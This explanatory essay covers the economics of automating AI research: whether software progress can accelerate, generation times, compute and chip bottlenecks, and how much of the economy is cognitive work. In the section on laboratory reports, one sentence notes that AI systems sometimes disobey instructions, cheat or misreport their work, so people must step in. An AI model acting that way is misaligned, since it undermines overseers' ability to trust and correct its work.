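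Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval was about 1.07 to 3.21, which only just excludes 1. The intervals for the other two areas were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

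They have little confidence in these data themselves. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a technique that came to language models largely from computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for software quality and had to assume that it was constant.

They also tried a different measure of research effort, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, $r$ is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Their figures give

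$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

The 1.1 is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of software efficiency, which is a threefold improvement each year. In the denominator, 1.3 is the growth rate of compute and 0.85 that of staff, weighted by their estimated shares of research spending. The denominator leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would lower the denominator and raise $r$. But if research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and compute stops growing, the effective value of $r$ is about a third as high.

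Growth in compute could also have inflated the estimates based on papers, because some ideas are useful only on large computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which improves performance a lot when developers train with plenty of compute but relatively little when they don't. Suppose the number of researchers doubled twice while software quality doubled three times, making $r$ 1.5. If one of those three doublings happened only because developers had more chips, the researchers would have achieved two without the extra chips, and $r$ would be 1.

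Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this problem. Let $T$ be the compute used for training, and suppose that an AI's capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Better algorithms raise capability until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, they make no difference until someone adds more chips. Someone who looked only at years when compute was growing fast might see steady gains from better algorithms and not suspect a limit. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that real algorithms behave this way, but they cite evidence that algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of the largest models, compared with 1.5 times at small scale.

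$r$ could also be higher, because most estimates leave out progress after the first stage of training, including better ways for models to use tools. Estimates based on the number of researchers also leave out improvements in their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. A single copy of a far more capable system might discover something that those copies never would.

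Software progress may also depend on training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own practice problems and check the answers, so automated researchers could probably keep producing useful data. Chan and colleagues point out that biology may depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Progress might then accelerate in subjects where answers are easy to check and hardly at all in others.

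Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments instead. For example, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group invents. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would be expensive, because the only sure way to test an idea at the largest scale is to do a training run of that size.

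### How long does one turn of the loop take?

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling ends after 17 months. If the equation held forever, all the later doublings would fit into the next two months, and software quality would reach infinity about 19 months after the start. That result, which nobody expects literally, shows that the equation is incomplete. One thing it omits is the time each improvement takes to come into use.

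The equation leaves out the time automated researchers need to find an improvement, train a model with it and put the model to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time. The equation instead treats progress as continuous, so that the slightest improvement immediately makes every automated researcher more productive.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, the software's quality can't become infinite in a finite time. With a minimum of one day, for example, there can be at most 365 generations in a year. Each one improves quality by a finite amount, so the year's total gain is finite too.

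To reach infinity by a finite date, infinitely many generations have to fit into the time before it. The speed explosion that Chalmers described meets this condition, because each generation takes half as long as the last. But it isn't enough for the generations to get shorter and shorter. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if two things are true:

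- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The improvements don't even have to get larger. If the generations shorten fast enough, adding the same amount each time will do.

Growth can still be extremely fast without reaching infinity. Exponential growth means growing by the same percentage in every period, so software that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is growing faster than exponentially. Even if this pattern continues forever, the software's quality is finite on every date. Economists' usual equation rules out this possibility, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it reaches infinity on a finite date. Once the loop takes a minimum amount of time, faster-than-exponential growth that always stays finite becomes the normal case.

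Holding the generation time fixed in Chan and colleagues' example shows how much difference this makes. They note that training runs can currently take three months or more. Suppose a company finishes a new generation of automated researchers every three months, and each generation works at a constant pace until the next replaces it. The other numbers stay the same.

| Months from the start | Improvement if progress is continuous | Improvement with three-month generations |
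|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 12 | 13-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 18 | 1,900-fold | 18-fold |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 110-fold |
| 30 | | 2,000-fold |

With three-month generations, the software takes about a year longer to get 2,000 times better. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the first generation improves the software by a factor of 1.4 and the tenth by a factor of 5.

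The automated researchers could also try to shorten the generation time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so automated researchers might keep making them faster. Researchers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues mention both options but don't know how much either can achieve.

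Ord expects self-improvement loops to run into a limit. An AI agent can rewrite the program that gives it access to tools and try the new version within seconds, but this probably stops helping quite soon if the model itself never changes. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks progress might accelerate while AI shortens the slow human steps, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

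This would make it hard to tell in advance how large an explosion will be. Shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth is heading towards infinity, because each generation might be making a bigger improvement than the last. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. He also warns against treating his result as reassurance. A steady tenfold speed-up would still bring ten years of progress every year.

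A measure of AI progress can become infinite without the AI's abilities becoming unlimited. For example, suppose progress is measured by the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite once the AI makes no mistakes on the test, but the AI could still be hopeless at other tasks or much slower than a later system. Ord says that METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has a similar problem.

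### Has the loop started to sustain itself?

AI already helps with AI research, so the feedback loop exists. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

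Their calculation multiplies three numbers, and progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1:

1. *The returns to research.* They estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so they set this number at 1.
2. *The effect of better algorithms on capability.* They estimate this at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points.
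3. *The effect of capability on research effort.* This is the proportion by which one extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research.

Nobody has measured the third number directly, but the value it has to reach can be calculated from the first two. Each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%, since $1 \times 6.5 \times 0.15$ is about 1. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

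The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by $4^{1/16} - 1$, or about 9%. At 15% a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

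Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and spreading a twofold gain over the same 16 points gives only about 4% a point. METR also doubts such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR adds that research could speed up substantially before AI has automated all of it.

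The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention one estimate that algorithms and training methods together improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% from Anthropic's survey would be above that threshold, though the 4% would still be below it. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. So the best estimate is that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but the evidence is too weak for us to be confident about how far it is from doing so.

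The effect of each point has probably also been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the early models could do much research. An average over the period since early 2025 may therefore understate the effect of the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

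### What the laboratories report

Most information about automating research comes from the companies trying to do it. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues quote, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

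These percentages don't measure how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is twice the gain its staff reported in the survey, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company, as it had at the software firm He and colleagues studied.

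Research also involves deciding what to try next. Anthropic, again testing its own models, compared them with human researchers on such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Skill at these decisions matters more for the loop than the amount of code does, because a company with unlimited programmers would still need good ideas for them to work on.

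OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research, since the company could have used those chips for something else. But the figure measures how much compute OpenAI put into automated research, not how much progress resulted.

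Chan and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 also failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport their work, so people still have to step in.

Some evidence comes from public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which an AI gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. An automated system has also produced its own research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

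According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Companies could publish better figures without revealing how their algorithms work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on researchers, on compute for experiments and on running AI to do research. They also want to know what share of technical advances AI produces.

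### A burst of progress that runs out

Even if these figures showed that progress had started to sustain itself, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process while another part stays the same. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the compute. If AI makes the first stage a thousand times as efficient, training still needs just over half the original compute. Further improvements to the first stage then save almost nothing, and progress slows until AI can improve the second.

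Some parts of the software can also improve only so far. If the programs that carry out a model's calculations already reach half of a chip's theoretical speed, better engineering can at most double their speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal.

Hard-to-automate work doesn't necessarily stop the acceleration. In a model of software and hardware progress by Davidson and others, which Chan and colleagues cite, sufficiently fast automation in both could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much they will hold back the rest.

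Progress could also speed up in AI research but not in most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the more likely outcome in the near term. AI might get much better at improving algorithms, proving theorems and writing programs, because a computer can quickly check the results. Skills whose results are harder to check might keep improving at close to the present rate. AI might eventually invent ways to learn those skills faster too, such as algorithms that need far fewer examples.

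## Would a shortage of chips hold the copies back?

An automated researcher with an idea for a better algorithm has to test it, usually by training a model. Both the researcher and the training run need chips, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide them between running researchers and running experiments.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments rather than short of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the work might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. The essay concludes that a company shouldn't run any automated researchers until they have better ideas than its best people, because the chips they run on could otherwise be used for experiments.

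This conclusion seems too strong. Dean forecasts that automated researchers will use about 6% of a leading company's compute in 2027. If the Gemini researcher's guess also holds for small changes, losing 6% of the compute would slow research by about 4%. Hundreds of thousands of automated researchers could easily make up for that by writing code faster and catching bugs before they ruin an experiment, even if their ideas were no better than people's.

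Still, the guess suggests that copying researchers helps less than adding chips. Suppose ten times as much of everything would make research ten times as fast. Ten times as much compute would account for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of two for ten times as many researchers. If the pattern continued, a thousand times as many researchers would make research only eight times as fast.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

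The pattern might not continue. With so many researchers and so few chips to test their ideas on, extra researchers might add nothing. Or they might think so carefully about each experiment that they need fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort, can describe both possibilities.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research labour $L$ and compute for experiments $K$ into a single quantity of research effort:

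$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. To see the effect of $\sigma$, suppose compute and labour have equal weights and the number of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
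|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times today's | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | about 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | the same as today's | the same as today's |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many copies are running. Whitfill and Wu show that software progress can then accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then eventually produce an explosion. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that the returns to research effort, $r$, must exceed 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $(1-\gamma)r$ must exceed 1, where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. If $\gamma$ is two-thirds, for example, $r$ must be above 3.

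The ceiling can still be very high. At an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited labour would make research about 30 times as fast, producing 30 years of progress in one year if that speed lasted. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but the shortage is a much weaker objection to a large burst of progress that later slows down.

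### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company divided its research budget between people and compute as efficiently as it could. When compute gets cheaper relative to people, such a company buys more compute for each researcher, and the size of this response gives the elasticity:

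$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}.$$

In this equation, $w$ is the cost of a researcher and $p$ is the cost of a unit of compute. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher, $\sigma$ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

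Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of units of compute. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the training run for a company's best model, the number of experiments the company can run is its research compute divided by the compute that training run used. Arithmetic operations got much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that such an experiment got more expensive. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

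Both answers come from the same observation that the companies put a growing share of their research budgets into compute over the years. If what they were buying had become cheaper, they must have been choosing to use a lot more of it in place of people. If it had become more expensive, they probably paid the higher price because they had no substitute. Similarly, a household that spends more on petrol after the price falls must be choosing to drive a lot more, but one that spends more after the price rises may have no other way to get to work.

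Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version that counts experiments, this means every company could always run the same number, so the data can't show what happens when a company can run more. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

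The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort, although a very high one. With equal weights, the ceiling would be around 300 times today's effort. Using only the data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1. All the data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and automation could change the ratio of researchers to chips far more than these companies have experienced.

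History is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between researchers and raw compute. Suppose that compute per researcher has grown ten-thousandfold since 2012 and that the two inputs matter equally today. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, a 1% increase in compute would have helped research in 2012 about 10,000 times as much as a 1% increase in staff. AI companies would have had reason to spend almost everything on chips and hire almost nobody, but they competed fiercely for researchers. The argument is weaker if the input is the number of experiments at the scale of the largest training runs, rather than raw compute. Those runs grew along with research compute, so the number of such experiments per researcher changed much less.

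### How well do small training runs predict large ones?

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends mostly on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small training runs of a fixed size, the size of the leading models doesn't matter. But if the smallest useful run grows along with the leading models, experiments stay expensive no matter how cheap computing becomes.

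Small runs can mislead a company that is comparing training methods, because some methods improve more than others as the runs get larger.

| Size of the training run | Errors with method B compared with method A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% more |
| 10 | 15% more |
| 100 | 9% more |
| 1,000 | 5% more |
| 10,000 | about the same |
| 100,000 | 5% fewer |

A company that tested both methods only at size 1 would reject B. If it ran each method at sizes 1, 10 and 100, it would see the gap closing steadily and could predict that B would eventually win. Those six runs together need about 2% of the compute of one run at size 10,000. But if results vary randomly by a few per cent from run to run, the company might have to repeat the small runs many times, or do larger ones, before it could trust the trend.

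Important methods may often be like B. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to discover and confirm. This fits the evidence from Cunningham and colleagues that algorithms have improved training more at large scale than at small scale. The XLab finding favours the version that counts experiments, but it describes the compute that human researchers needed, and more capable researchers might have found the same improvements with less.

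Whitfill and Wu account for how well a company can predict large runs from small ones. A company that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. If this skill stays constant, it doesn't affect $\sigma$ or whether progress accelerates. But if automated researchers keep getting better at it, their thinking replaces compute.

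The copies could also get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments and one in 20 leads to an improvement, for a total of five. If its researchers learn to pick ideas that work one time in five, it gets 20. If they also learn to recognise a failure after a tenth of the run, the average experiment uses 28% as much compute as before. The company can then run about 357 experiments and get 71 improvements, 14 times as many as at first.

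This way of saving compute has a limit. Even if every idea worked, 100 full runs would produce only 100 improvements, 20 times the original number. To go further, the researchers would have to find bigger improvements, learn from smaller runs or get more chips.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, but they may not solve the problem. If training becomes twice as efficient, an experiment that reaches last year's level of performance needs half the compute. But the company will also use the new algorithm in its main training run, so its best model improves too. Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of experiments the company can run at the level of its best model then stays the same. Improvements made after the main training, such as better tools or instructions for a finished model, are the least affected by this limit because testing them doesn't require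 training a large model.

### Taking over the chips that already exist

A company could also ease the shortage by getting more chips, most quickly by using ones that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models or did other work, such as choosing which posts people see on social media.

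Renting every working AI chip in the world would have given OpenAI about nine times as much compute. Epoch earlier estimated that hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s could support 7 million digital workers. At the same rate, the equivalent of 16 million H100s could support more than 200 million. So the computation-first claim that copies could spread over existing hardware holds up well, at least for the first tenfold increase.

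Such transfers can happen quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. The price, which includes part of a second data centre, is up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 was already built, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction. But the chips' owners will want to be paid, and other customers will bid for them too. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year.

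A developer can also move chips from one job to another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If it had stopped serving customers, it could have doubled its compute for research, but it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips.

### How fast can the stock of chips grow?

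Once the existing chips are in use, factories have to make more. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which is extremely fast for an industrial product. Even at that pace, another tenfold increase would take about two years. If factories only repeated their 2025 output each year, the stock would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents to 33 million, 47 million and then 60 million. Its growth rate would fall from 67% in the first year to 29% in the third.

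Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a growing share of the world's chips. A developer's share can't keep growing indefinitely. In an Epoch AI scenario, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

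Money would also become a problem. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. To keep quadrupling their compute after their share stopped growing, developers would need this spending to more than double every year, even though chips are getting cheaper for the same performance. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, about as much as the whole world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop otherwise, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and researchers can keep improving the software.

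A data centre needs processors, fast memory, a building and electricity at the same time, so a shortage of any one can leave the others idle. If manufacturers make three times as many processors as last year but only twice as much memory, a third of the processors can't be used until there is more memory. Copies need a lot of memory to run, so a memory shortage would be especially bad for them.

Electricity use shows how quickly the physical requirements can grow. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. The number of H100-equivalents rose faster than the power they used, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. But if OpenAI's power use tripled every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. OpenAI's forecast for 2027, in the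 low double digits of gigawatts, is already below that trend.

Installing finished chips can be much quicker than making them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get new hardware working. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Better planning software could probably cut such delays further. A new chip factory takes years because people have to put up the building and fill it with some of the world's most complicated machines.

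### Three feedback loops with different delays

AI could help design and make chips as well as use them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops that each give AI more or better computing.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Odds that this loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | $10^{12}$ times |
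| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | $10^{5}$ times |

The room for growth is in effective compute, which includes gains from better software. The odds and the room for growth are the researchers' own judgements, which they call very rough. The odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

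Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest. Twice as many robots and factories should be able to build about twice as many new ones, as long as they don't run out of raw materials, and any improvement in the robots then makes the next doubling faster. Software can change much sooner, but its odds of accelerating depend on the value of $r$, which is uncertain.

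The case for chip technology is that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings in the computing power a dollar can buy. The figure would be lower if only the thinking doubled and the laboratories stayed the same, and it will probably fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought expects AI to take over this research later than software research, because many of the experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, leaving little training data.

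Even a perfect chip design would not improve the chips already in data centres. Suppose the world starts the year with one unit of AI compute and its factories add two more at a steady rate, roughly as they did in 2025. If AI doubled the performance of new chips overnight, but the factories needed six months to switch to the new design, the world would finish the year with four units instead of three. By contrast, software that was twice as efficient would benefit all the existing chips as soon as their owners installed it.

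Some advances in chips take effect much faster than others. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, but an improved circuit-printing machine from the Dutch company ASML takes longer because it first has to be built and installed in a factory.

The room for growth is even more speculative than the odds. For software, Forethought's researchers suppose that the first AI to match the best human experts takes $10^{29}$ operations to train, compared with about $10^{24}$ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. That leaves five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement before software learns as efficiently as a person, and they guess that another seven might be possible. If the first such AI took only $10^{27}$ operations, the total would be ten orders of magnitude instead of twelve.

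They expect chips of the present kind to improve by about two orders of magnitude. The full six orders of magnitude would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth, and by another nine if people or machines could capture all the sun's output in space.

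### When one loop helps another

Feedback loops too weak to accelerate progress separately might still do so together. As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Neither is enough alone, because both figures are below 1. But the number of automated researchers depends on software and chips together, so each doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings in that number, and progress speeds up. For this reason, Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three loops.

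*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for explosive growth. Its model has a technological loop, in which research in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

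In one simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. If this is right, the rest of the economy can start to reinforce progress in software while it is still far from fully automated. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough, but that is a demanding condition for chip-making, where the remaining tasks include mining, construction and running factories.

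How the loops fit together matters more for the speed of the transition than whether each would accelerate eventually. Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- *Gradual.* Software and chip design aren't enough for acceleration, so it has to wait for automated chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.
- *Bumpy.* Software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows down. Acceleration resumes later as AI improves the design and production of chips.
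- *Rapid.* Software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so the slower loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

In both the gradual and the bumpy scenarios, there is a long wait for industry to expand before AI becomes far more capable than people. In the rapid scenario, the wait is short because AI works out how to build chip factories much faster than anyone can now, though it still needs people or robots to do the construction.

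## How much of the economy could change without robots?

Suppose chips become plentiful and companies can run as many digital workers as they like, but robots stay rare and clumsy. AI could then write any contract or design any bridge, but people would still have to lay bricks and bandage wounds. How much the economy changed would depend on how much work needs no physical presence, and on how well more of that work could make up for a shortage of physical work.

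### Counting the work that needs no body

The usual starting figure comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which estimated early in the Covid-19 pandemic that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of US wages. The share of jobs that can be done from home is lower in poorer countries.

To make the estimate, Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or if operating vehicles and machines was very important to the job. They counted every remaining occupation as possible from home, so they describe the result as an upper bound. It includes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers, because many schools were teaching online at the time. Assuming that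 teaching must happen in a classroom lowers the 37% by about five percentage points.

Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI looked at tasks instead, because automation rarely takes over a whole occupation at once. He used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in the same database, and it labeled 34% of them as remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Most jobs therefore include some important physical work, so an employer can't replace the whole person with software.

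Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give a much higher figure in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's economic research institute. They put 62.4% of US workers in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work. That category includes surgeons, nurses and shop assistants, so it is far too broad to measure what software could do without a body. They use it as a ceiling on what AI might eventually affect. Their starting values for mid-2026 are much lower. AI affects tasks that account for 14% of labour income, and people use AI for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total.

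Wages are only part of a country's income, because some goes to the owners of buildings, machines and other capital. If labour gets 60% of income, the remote jobs, which earn 46% of wages, account for about 28% of all income. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a similar figure of one-third for cognitive labour.

None of these figures measures how much an economy could produce with remote work alone. An ambulance dispatcher can work from home, but extra dispatchers won't get patients to hospital sooner if all the ambulances are already out. Dingel and Neiman warned against reading their percentages as shares of output, because they thought jobs done at home and jobs done elsewhere probably depend heavily on each other.

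### What happens to work that becomes abundant

In many pre-industrial societies, farming produced most of the economy's output. In the United States it now makes up only 1% to 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces. Farms became vastly more productive, but people can eat only so much, so food got cheaper and they spent their money on other things. Even a huge improvement in tractors would now add very little to GDP. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Products from the fast-improving parts of the economy get cheaper, and overall growth comes to depend on the parts that improve slowly.

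An industry doesn't always become less important to the economy when its product gets cheaper. Barnett gives the example of British textiles in the Industrial Revolution. Powered machinery made cloth much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the industry became more important to the economy. Much of the disagreement about AI without robots is over whether cognitive work will turn out more like cloth or more like food, which became a smaller part of the economy as it got cheaper.

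Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a model where production consists of many tasks and machines take them over one by one. Automating a task increases the share of income that goes to machines, while the tasks machines already do get cheaper and shrink in importance. These two effects can roughly balance, which, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, helps explain how economies could automate so much in the past while growth stayed steady. In some versions of the model, growth is modest even when machines do nearly everything, because a few essential tasks remain slow. Growth explodes in other versions, where AI automates all the work of producing goods and ideas.

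Charles Jones has since developed the argument using the idea of weak links. If every task is essential, the economy is like a chain, and making some links infinitely strong doesn't help much if the others stay the same.

### An economy with two kinds of task

To see how much this can matter, let $C$ be the amount of cognitive work and $P$ the amount of physical work, both equal to 1 today. Total output $Y$ follows the formula Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and chips, with equal weights on $C$ and $P$. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is now between cognitive and physical work.

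At an elasticity of one half, the formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/C + 1/P}.$$

If physical work stays at 1 and AI increases cognitive work tenfold, total output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited cognitive work would only double output, to 2, and the first tenfold increase achieves most of that gain.

At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{CP}$. Ten times as much cognitive work then multiplies output by 3.2, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 10, and output has no ceiling.

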